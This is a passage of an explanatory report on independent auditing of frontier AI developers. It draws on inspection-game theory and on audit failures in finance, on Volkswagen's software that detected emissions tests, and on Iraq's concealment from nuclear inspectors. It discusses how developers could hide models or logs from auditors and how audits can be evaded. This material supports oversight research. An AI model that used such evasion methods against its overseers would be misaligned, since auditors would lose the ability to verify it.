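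The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided in good faith that its software falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an employer that complies from one that doesn't. An employer with a bad audit result may also find it safer to decide that it never needed an audit.

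The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints to find violations and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place.

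Seventeen potential cases among 32 companies is a high rate, but the sample is small and the auditors could not always establish whether the law applied. The pattern looks more like negligence and avoidance than deception. Few employers had reason to forge an audit when they could publish nothing and probably face no consequences.

### Accusations of broken safety commitments

Critics have begun to accuse frontier developers of breaking their published safety promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating an international pledge by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. It had published a short report a few weeks after the release and a longer one later, so the dispute was largely about timing and detail.

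In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. The group argued that this also violated a California law that holds developers to their published frameworks.

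OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

OpenAI's intent is unclear, and it did not hide its reasoning. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had explained its decision in the safety report published with the model. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that the model fell outside it. An auditor would have found full compliance if it accepted OpenAI's reading, but might not have if it took the words at face value. More access to the model would not have resolved the disagreement, because it was about what the rule meant.

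### How common is deception?

Nobody knows how often companies deceive the people who check them, because only the exposed cases can be counted. Reuters learned about Japan from internal documents, and Giglietto happened to compare two sources. If another company had cleaned up its search results and kept its documents private, its regulators would have seen only an improvement. The exposed cases probably overrepresent companies that are large, heavily studied and prone to leaks, which is partly why Meta appears so often here. Its record doesn't show that other companies behave the same way or that they are more honest.

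News coverage also exaggerates the problem in some ways. Audits in which the company told the truth rarely make the news, and a critic's accusation is usually more prominent than the company's reply. The two New York reviews avoid this bias by starting from a list of employers rather than from known scandals, but they measure missing documents and possible violations of one law, not whether companies lied.

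Intent is even harder to establish. The Japanese case is the only one of these with documents in which staff describe an aim of changing what their checkers would see, and Meta disputes that interpretation. Settlements, technical explanations and vague rules often leave intent unclear. Auditors who waited for proof of intent before guarding against deception would nearly always be too late. Treating every gap as a lie would also lead to mistakes, since the available evidence suggests that Facebook did not lie about its missing users. The earlier example assumed that five of 100 developers were making a false claim, but the real figure could be one or thirty, and auditors have to decide how suspicious to be without knowing it.

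## How strong must checking be to deter cheating, and does suspicion cost cooperation?

Auditors can work out how much checking would make cheating not worth the risk without knowing how many companies cheat. Game theorists began studying this problem in the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. In their model, called the inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides whether to check, and the inspected party decides whether to break the rules. Each knows that the other is choosing strategically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the model's uses, which include arms control, environmental surveillance and financial auditing.

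### When cheating stops paying

Let G be what a company gains by cheating if nobody finds out, and F what it loses if the auditor catches it. The audit rate p is the chance that an audit takes place. The detection probability d is the chance that an audit, once carried out, uncovers a violation that exists. A cheating company therefore gets caught with probability p × d. It then loses its gain and pays F, while an honest company gets zero either way. On average, cheating brings in G − pd(G + F), which falls to zero when

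p = G / (d(G + F)).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty.

Suppose G is $10 million and F is $40 million. The overall chance of getting caught must then reach 10/50, or 20%, to deter cheating. If an audit detects half of all violations, the auditor must audit 40% of the time. If an audit detects only one in ten, the auditor would have to audit 200% of the time, which is impossible. Even if it were audited every time, a company that cheated would keep its $10 million in nine cases out of ten and pay $40 million in the tenth, for an average profit of $5 million.

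| Detection probability | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 40 | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | impossible | 100% |

The detection probability d depends on the kind of violation, and a company that plans to cheat can choose the kind its auditor is worst at finding. An auditor who recomputes every score in the invented developer's register may catch 90% of arithmetic mistakes but will almost never catch a thirteenth model that managers left out of the register, so d for that violation is close to zero.

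More frequent audits would help if each had an independent chance of finding a violation. If that chance is 10%, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three audits finds the violation, which is enough to deter cheating in the example. But three auditors who read the same false register will all miss the same model. Audits that accept the company's statements therefore cannot deter concealment, however often they take place.

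There are so few frontier developers that auditors could examine every one of them every year. Deterrence would then depend only on detection and penalties. If a company gains G by cheating and an audit catches a violation with probability d, the penalty has to be at least G(1 − d)/d. That equals the gain if audits catch half of violations and is nine times the gain if they catch a tenth. Meta, for example, estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion. To deter a company from evading a cost of that size, the penalty would have to be at least $2 billion if audits catch half of violations and $18 billion if they catch a tenth.

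The formula's results are only as reliable as its inputs, which are guesses for a frontier developer. Nobody has a reliable figure for what a few weeks' lead over a competitor is worth. The penalty includes lost customers and departing staff as well as fines, and the managers who decide to cheat may have left before the company faces it. The formula does show that auditors cannot make up for very poor detection by auditing more often.

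### Why higher penalties may not reduce cheating

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but real auditors and regulators adjust to what they find. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that ignoring this leads to serious mistakes. He compares a driver deciding whether to speed with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The police respond to how many people speed, but the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people carry umbrellas.

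In his model, enforcement takes effort, so police prefer to enforce the law only when drivers break it. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because if the police enforce, drivers slow down, the police then stop enforcing, and drivers speed again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

To apply this to auditing, suppose that an audit costs the auditor 1, that catching a cheater is worth 20 to the auditor, and that d is 0.5. An audit is worthwhile if at least 10% of companies cheat, since 10% × 0.5 × 20 = 1. The auditor does fewer audits when cheating is below that level and more when it is above. Companies are indifferent between cheating and honesty when the audit rate is 40%. In equilibrium, 10% of companies cheat and 40% are audited.

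If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, companies behave better for a while, but the auditor then finds fewer violations and audits less. Eventually the audit rate settles at 20%, and 10% of companies cheat, as before. The penalty isn't part of the auditor's calculation, so raising it doesn't change the long-run level of cheating. Tsebelis shows that rewards for obeying the law have the same result, and he extends the argument to regulated industries.

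Tsebelis also shows that the equilibrium is the same even if the players aren't very clever and merely switch to whatever has been working better for them. His empirical support is thinner. As indirect evidence for his theory, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that could not confirm that penalties deter crime. But he acknowledges that places with more crime may tend to adopt harsher penalties, and this would make even a real deterrent effect hard to confirm.

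He advises changing the enforcer's incentives. In the example, halving the cost of an audit would reduce cheating from 10% to 5%, and raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce it to about 6%. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested a related idea by changing how environmental auditors were chosen and paid.

### Committing to an audit rate

An auditor can escape this equilibrium by committing to an audit rate in advance, which game theorists call "inspector leadership". If the auditor in the example binds itself to audit slightly more than 40% of the time, whatever it finds, every company does better by being honest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the committed inspector uses essentially the same random schedule as before, but the inspected party now obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether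 to inspect, with odds the other side can verify.

Commitment also makes higher penalties useful again. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the auditor can halve the audit rate it commits to, from 40% to 20%, and still deter everyone.

The commitment is hard to keep because, if deterrence works, audit after audit finds nothing, and whoever pays for them will be tempted to stop. Avenhaus describes a mild version of this in Munich, where in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half the inspectors' costs. If every passenger bought a ticket, the inspectors would collect no fines, even though they would be doing their job perfectly. Avenhaus also suspects that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. A low number of catches can therefore mean good deterrence or poor detection, and the same is true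 when an auditor of an AI company reports no violations year after year.

A company may also be able to count its auditor's visits, and so know when none are left. Suppose an auditor can make only one visit in two quarters, always detects a violation during a visit, and imposes a penalty four times the gain from cheating. If the company knows that the visit will come in the first quarter, it can cheat safely in the second. Under von Stengel's formula, the auditor visits in the first quarter with a probability of one in six, and otherwise visits in the second. The company then has no reason to cheat in the first quarter, and can cheat safely in the second only if the auditor has already come.

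Frontier developers would expect an annual audit, but the auditor could keep them from predicting which claims it will examine. It could announce that it will investigate, say, a third of all claims in depth, and draw them at random after the company has submitted its records. A law or a long contract that fixes the audit budget in advance would prevent cuts to save money after several clean years.

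### How many accused companies would be guilty?

Suppose 5% of companies cheat, and an audit catches 60% of the cheaters but wrongly flags 5% of the honest companies. Out of 1,000 companies, the audit flags on average 30 of the 50 cheaters and 47.5 of the 950 honest companies. Only 30 of the 77.5 flagged companies, about 39%, are cheating.

The share of flagged companies that are guilty depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 1% of companies cheat, only about 11% of those flagged are guilty, and if 30% cheat, about 84% are. Successful deterrence therefore makes flags less reliable, because the audit still flags honest companies when few cheats remain.

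An auditor can respond by testing flagged companies a second time. If the second test has the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 88% of the companies that fail both are cheating. But only 36% of cheats fail both tests, so with the earlier gain of 10 and penalty of 40, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 33% to 56%. The second test should use different evidence, since an honest company that lost one set of logs would fail any test that relies on them.

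False accusations also weaken deterrence directly, because a company that expects punishment anyway has less reason to be honest. Avenhaus includes this effect in a version of his model with false alarms. In the first example, d was 0.5 and an audit rate of 40% was enough. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the honest companies it audits, and they suffer the full penalty, the required rate rises to 43%. If it wrongly flags 25%, the required rate rises to 67%.

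These percentages are harder to apply to a handful of AI companies. For a group of ten developers, "5% of companies cheat" can only mean that the auditor thinks each one has a 5% chance of cheating. False alarms are still a problem, because if all ten are honest and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, there is a 40% chance that the audit accuses at least one of them. With so few companies, the accusation would probably make the news, and the auditor could not point to hundreds of correct verdicts in its defence.

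### Does suspicion breed resistance?

According to Avenhaus, arms control officials have often objected to game theorists' assumption that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that showing inspections make honesty the best policy requires working out what would happen if a state were dishonest. This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't address the practical worry that people may behave worse when treated as potential cheats.

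Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed that worry into a theory of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that companies have mixed motives, and that a regulator who begins with punishment will antagonise those that were willing to comply. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator persuades and advises. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally criminal charges or the loss of the company's licence. A company that starts cooperating moves back down. The severe penalties at the top are meant to make persuasion at the bottom more effective.

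This fits many disputes about AI companies, including those in which the company openly explains how it reads an ambiguous rule. But the regulator has to notice when a company isn't cooperating. A company that hides its thirteenth model looks cooperative, so it stays at the base of the pyramid and receives advice. Ayres and Braithwaite's argument is about how harshly to respond to a violation, so an auditor can accept it and still check every company's evidence for signs of deception. If the auditor finds a missing model by searching computing records without the company's guidance, the first response could still be a private request for an explanation.

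The best-known experimental evidence that control can backfire comes from Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, received 120 points and could transfer any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. Before the transfer, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 if the principal imposed it and 23 if not. Some agents apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than it required. When the minimum was 20, the two averages were nearly the same.

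Later experiments have produced mixed results. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that studies in different countries found different shares of people who dislike control and a different balance between its benefits and hidden costs. They suggest that institutions may influence how people react, and ran their own experiment because earlier studies had not examined this systematically.

Falk and Kosfeld measured generosity, and their agents had no way to hide what they gave, so the experiment bears more on what a company volunteers to its auditor than on whether it lies. Companies do volunteer useful information. Pymetrics gave its auditors an internal study, and METR learned about the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic mentioned it. A company that felt insulted might hand over only what its contract listed.

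In a made-up example, 20 of 100 companies have made an honest error and five are concealing a violation. A friendly audit catches 80% of the errors and 10% of the concealed violations, or 16 errors and 0.5 violations on average. Companies give a suspicious auditor less help, so a suspicious audit catches only 60% of the errors, but it catches half of the concealed violations, or 12 errors and 2.5 violations on average. The suspicious audit finds two more concealed violations but misses four more errors. Leaving deterrence aside, that may or may not be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much help an AI company withdraws from a suspicious auditor, so the drop from 80% to 60% is a guess.

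Research on taxpayers gives some reason to think that authorities can be both trusted and strict. Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl proposed in 2008 that people pay tax voluntarily when they trust the authorities and reluctantly when they think the authorities are powerful enough to catch them. In a 2019 study, Larissa Batrancea and colleagues tested this idea with more than 14,000 students in 44 countries. The students read about an imaginary country whose tax authorities were more or less trustworthy and more or less powerful. Both qualities increased the students' stated willingness to pay, though each made less difference when the other was already high. Students' answers about an imaginary country are weak evidence of what a company's lawyers would do, but the results do not suggest that power undermines compliance.

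### Evidence from Danish taxpayers

Field experiments measure what people do when their own money is at stake. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) studied more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

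The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had already reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so Danes as a whole appeared very honest. The contrast suggests that much of this honesty came from a lack of opportunity. It isn't perfect proof, because people who want to evade tax may choose work that leaves no third-party record, and even thorough audits miss some evasion.

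On average, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year, so the audits did not provoke resistance overall, though some individuals may have resented the audit and reported less. People who received a threatening letter also declared more, and the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

The most useful lesson for an AI auditor is probably the value of third-party reports. Most of what outsiders know about a frontier developer's internal work resembles self-reported income, because the developer is the only source. A cloud provider's record of computing time is closer to a bank's report. However, a Danish employer usually has little to gain by hiding a worker's wages, whereas a cloud provider may have invested in the developer it supplies. A developer with its own data centres may also have no outside supplier of computing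 time. The 0.3% figure is therefore an optimistic guide to how honest AI companies would be if auditors had such records.

The findings from the letters apply less well to AI auditing. A tax office can test a threat on thousands of people and measure the average response. There are only a handful of AI developers, so one company's decision to change its lawyers could affect the results more than the audit does.

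### Evidence from workplace inspections

Companies may not react to checks as individuals do. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected companies in dangerous industries in California with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions. The state's safety agency had chosen some workplaces at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

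They found no sign that inspections harmed the companies. About 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The estimates for growth were less precise. Sales grew by 0.2% more at inspected companies, but the data were compatible with an effect anywhere from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain.

The inspections were random, but the comparison was not quite a randomised trial. In a review, the US Department of Labor noted that the researchers didn't know which companies had been in the original draw, so they constructed the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies on their list, and some of those companies may have ended up in the comparison group. The Department rated the causal evidence "moderate". It accepted that inspections explained at least part of the improvement, because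 the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

Levine and his co-authors used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that companies keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order companies to fix them, so a company can appear more dangerous after an inspection merely because it has started recording injuries more fully. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few such factories millions of dollars for poor records. The number of safety incidents that an AI company logs could rise after a strict audit for the same reason, and a reader who took the log at face value would conclude that the audit had done harm.

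This study is good evidence that unrequested inspections can improve companies' behaviour without obvious economic damage, but weaker evidence that they deter concealment. According to Levine, inspected companies may have improved because they fixed violations, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. All three would help a negligent company. He also notes that the study didn't measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces, which is the effect the inspection game describes. Injuries were common enough that the study could detect a 9.4% drop across 818 companies. The worst failures that AI auditors want to prevent are rare, and there are only a few developers, so a comparable study couldn't detect a change in how often they happen.

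Californian employers and Danish taxpayers also had no right to refuse. In METR's pilot, any of the four developers could have withdrawn silently after reading its private report. In a voluntary scheme, the main drawback of suspicion may be that companies leave, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. An auditor could discourage this by publishing the list of participants at the start, so that customers and regulators would notice a departure. A legal duty to undergo audits would prevent companies from leaving, though a reluctant company could still do only the minimum the law required.

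## How did finance, vehicle testing and nuclear inspection come to assume deception?

Listed companies, carmakers and most states with nuclear reactors cannot turn inspectors away as easily as an AI developer can. Yet for decades their inspectors took important things on trust. The inspectors became more suspicious only after large-scale deception, and even now they do not presume that everyone lies.

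### Finance

In the early 1890s the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill, an English company, overstated the amount and value of its cotton and yarn four years in a row. The company seemed to be flourishing and paid dividends out of profits it had not made. Its auditors copied the manager's stock figures into the balance sheet with the note "as per manager's certificate". After the company collapsed, a judge ordered the auditors to repay the dividends.

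The Court of Appeal overturned that order in 1896, in a judgment reprinted in the casebook *Accountants' Legal Responsibility*. Lord Justice Lopes called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound" and said auditors could assume that trusted employees were honest unless something aroused suspicion. Lord Justice Lindley protested "against the notion that an auditor is bound to be suspicious".

The auditors could have caught the manager by checking his stock figures against the company's own books, which recorded how much cotton it bought and how much yarn it sold. Suppose a mill starts the year empty, buys 1,000 tonnes of cotton, spins it all and sells 700 tonnes of yarn. Spinning wasted 20–25% of the cotton, so between 50 and 100 tonnes of yarn should be left. If the manager reports 300 tonnes, he is wrong or lying. Lindley agreed that this check would have exposed the fraud, but he thought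 the auditors had no reason to make it, since nobody suspected the manager. This is circular, because the check would have given them a reason to suspect him. Lindley also saw no apparent conflict between the manager's interest and his duty, although anyone running a failing company has a reason to hide the failure.

The judges also worried about cost. Lopes noted that auditors earned only moderate fees, and thought that holding them liable for ingenious frauds would make their position "intolerable". One London newspaper complained that the ruling turned auditors into counting machines, according to the Hawke's Bay Herald's *The Duties of Auditors* (1896). The Herald, a New Zealand paper, sided with the court. It suggested letting auditors call in a valuer of their choice, and prosecuting company officers who certified false stock figures.

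American auditors were still leaving stock unchecked decades later. *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999) describes how Price Waterhouse took on the drug company of that name in 1924 and agreed not to inspect its stock or contact the customers who owed it money. The company turned out to have overstated both its stock and its customers' debts. After the scandal broke in 1938, US auditors began to routinely attend stock counts and write to customers. But the auditors in this case testified that they had received letters directly from five Canadian suppliers, confirming how much of the company's stock the suppliers were storing. The suppliers were fronts for the fraud, which shows that evidence from outside a company is only useful if its source is independent of the company.

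By the end of the twentieth century, US standards required "professional scepticism", a questioning attitude that presumes neither dishonesty nor complete honesty. In *Earnings Management and Fraud* (2000), a review of the American auditing profession, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness contrasted this attitude with that of forensic auditors, who investigate known or suspected frauds and generally assume dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise. The panel noted a widespread belief that turning every audit into a fraud investigation would cost far more than it was worth, so it proposed adding a "forensic-type" phase to ordinary audits. It also observed that frauds often begin in the first three quarters of the financial year, when auditors do only a limited review.

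The magazine CFO reports that the panel wanted auditors to "presume the possibility of dishonesty at various levels of management" and to add an element of surprise. The profession's rule-makers spent two years on these ideas and then adopted a much weaker version.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the bankruptcies of the telecoms company WorldCom and the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in partnerships it controlled. The Act made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors.

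The Act changed who oversees auditors more than what auditors assume. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), the PCAOB began in 2003 by adopting the profession's own standards on an interim basis. The Center for Audit Quality (2013), an industry body, quoted their neutral wording in a presentation, and it remains in today's *AS 1000*. In 2022, the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* called it "deeply concerning" that some auditors began by stressing the limits of their responsibility for finding fraud.

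### The revised fraud standard

The IAASB's revised *ISA 240* goes further, though not as far as some regulators wanted. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for many companies it will first cover the 2027 accounts.

The old version of the fraud standard told auditors to stay sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of the managers' honesty. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board deleted the phrase so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". Some people it consulted objected because the phrase explicitly told auditors to set their earlier beliefs aside.

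The board also deleted a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records a sharp disagreement about this. Accounting firms and professional bodies worried that readers might misinterpret the deletion as making auditors more responsible for authenticating documents, while audit regulators wanted the board to remove the same principle from *ISA 200*, its general standard. The board left that decision to a separate project, so the principle remains in *ISA 200*. Under the revised fraud standard, auditors must investigate a document that looks suspicious, for instance because someone edited it after its supposed completion date, but they don't have to run tests designed to find forgeries.

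The IAASB also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones. Instead, it requires auditors to start by presuming that a company's revenue figures carry a risk of fraud. They must also treat it as a fraud risk that managers could override the company's controls, however trustworthy the managers seem. Auditors have to vary their procedures unpredictably, avoid favouring evidence that supports management, and obtain evidence that they have seen all the entries in the company's accounts. Managers still have to sign a statement that they have disclosed any fraud they know about.

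Nobody can yet say what the revised standard will achieve, and the effect of the earlier reforms is hard to measure. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose clients all had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The scrutiny exposed frauds that had started earlier. From the increase in detected frauds, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Their evidence comes from the years around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it doesn't show whether the Act helped.

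Old ways of deceiving auditors still sometimes work. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The banks said the documents confirming the deposits were forgeries. McKesson & Robbins had deceived its auditors in much the same way more than 80 years earlier.

### Vehicle testing

Regulators used to rely mainly on laboratory tests to approve new car models, and manufacturers ran many of these tests themselves. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The European schedule lasted just under 20 minutes and was the same for every car. Regulators assumed that a car with low emissions on the rollers would have fairly low emissions on the road.

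Regulators had already had one warning. In 1998, seven truck engine makers agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion with the US government, which had accused them of programming engines to pollute more on the highway than in the official test. Road tests of trucks followed, but regulators still tested cars mainly in the laboratory.

Volkswagen put software that recognised emissions tests into about 11 million diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering was useful because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to turn. Moritz Contag and other computer scientists later analysed the software and found that it also compared the distance travelled with the time since the engine started. It kept the emission controls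 fully on while the car stayed within a narrow band around a known test schedule, and turned them down once the car left that band. With the controls turned down, the American cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014. They fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads in California. The two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by between 5 and 35 times on most routes, though both had passed on the rollers at a state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The non-profit that commissioned the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. The tests worked even though the testers suspected nothing,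 because Volkswagen's software recognised official tests by their driving schedule, and ordinary driving didn't match it.

Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. It then put a car back on the rollers and repeated one section of the standard test over and over. The software was not designed for this, and emissions climbed as the run went on. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

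Within days the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under any normal driving conditions, and it declined to say what the extra tests would be. The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. The drive takes 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic, and the route can vary. Since 2020, EU countries have also had to check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

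Reasonable evidence suggests that the road test worked. The EU had limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre since 2014, but in road measurements compiled by the ICCT, 15 early models built to that limit emitted about seven times as much on average. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have since recorded much lower emissions from models that had to pass the road test. The legal limit in the laboratory hadn't changed, so the new test probably explains much of the improvement. But the road test covers only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can still design a car that does well within those ranges and worse outside them.

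### Nuclear inspection

Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. From the early 1970s it followed a model agreement called INFCIRC/153. Each state declared what nuclear material it had and where. Inspectors then counted and measured the material, and left cameras and seals so that nobody could move it unseen.

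The IAEA's inspectors also did the calculation that the Kingston auditors had left out. They took the amount of material a plant had at the start of a period, added what came in, subtracted what went out, and compared the result with what was there at the end. The IAEA wanted to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The inspectors were therefore quite suspicious about declared material. The agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice they relied on the state to tell them where to look.

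Iraq exploited this. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they discovered that thousands of people had been working on a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. More visits to the declared buildings or more precise measurements there would not have uncovered the programme. Iraq's register of nuclear material had the same flaw as the invented developer's list of twelve models.

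The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the older agreements, in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can detect a single microscopic particle of uranium. The agency compares the results with satellite images, trade records and the state's declarations, looking for undeclared activity.

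An inspection in Iran in 2003 showed how well such sampling can work. Iran had not yet signed the protocol, but it let inspectors take samples at a recently renovated workshop in Tehran. Despite the renovation, they found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material. Iran blamed the most highly enriched particles on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA eventually found that most of the evidence supported this. The samples proved that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but only partly explained what it had omitted.

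More than 140 states now apply the protocol. Nobody knows how many secret programmes it has prevented, because a state that gives up the idea leaves no programme to count. The states that worry inspectors most can also refuse to join or withdraw. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors.

Iraq also shows how hard it is for a state that has cheated to prove that it has stopped. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records of the destruction. For years it could not prove that the weapons were gone, and the United States and its allies treated the gaps in its records as concealment. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and the American-led search that followed found no such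 programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

### What carries over to AI

Inspectors in all these fields now try to be less predictable, but AI companies can react much faster than a carmaker or a government. With two hours' notice, a company could probably delete logs or switch to another model, while a government could not clean uranium dust out of a building in that time. A test agency can buy a used Volkswagen from its owner, so the manufacturer has no chance to prepare it. An auditor can do the same with a model whose weights are public, as METR did with DeepSeek's, but not with one that runs only on the developer's servers.

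Honest companies also change their software all the time. The cars of one model stay much the same for years, so testing a few gives evidence about the rest. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep inspections of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with reviews after major releases and continuous automated checks of the software.

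AI auditors also have less evidence from outsiders than financial auditors do. A genuine sale can be checked against the buyer's records, but a developer's internal work, like the Danes' self-reported income, often can't be checked against anyone else's. Even a cloud provider that knows how much computing time a developer used may not know what it was for.

Undeclared AI work would be the hardest thing for an auditor to find. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and scatters particles that inspectors can still find after a building is renovated. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so an auditor can look for large data centres, chip purchases and power use. There is little else to find outside the data centre, and an engineer can copy a finished model onto a few disks without leaving any such physical trace. Researchers are trying to develop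 checks on computing hardware reliable enough for an international treaty.

Even with good hardware records, an AI auditor would have more trouble than a nuclear inspector deciding how large a gap in the records matters. The amount of uranium-235 that concerns the IAEA, 25 kilograms, stays the same from year to year, while the computing needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. A gap that was harmless last year could therefore hide the training of a dangerous model this year.

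## How do the proposed AI Assurance Levels move from trust to suspicion?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who spent seven years working on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. He hopes that AI auditors can prepare for a crisis instead of waiting for one to happen, which is what inspectors in older industries did. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that proposes the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), came out at the same time as AVERI's launch.

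Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI does not intend to become an auditing firm, though Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits. Its donors include a specialised AI insurer, and several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test frontier models. These organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know the work better than almost anyone.

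An AAL describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, and it isn't a grade for safety. An auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Abstraction errors

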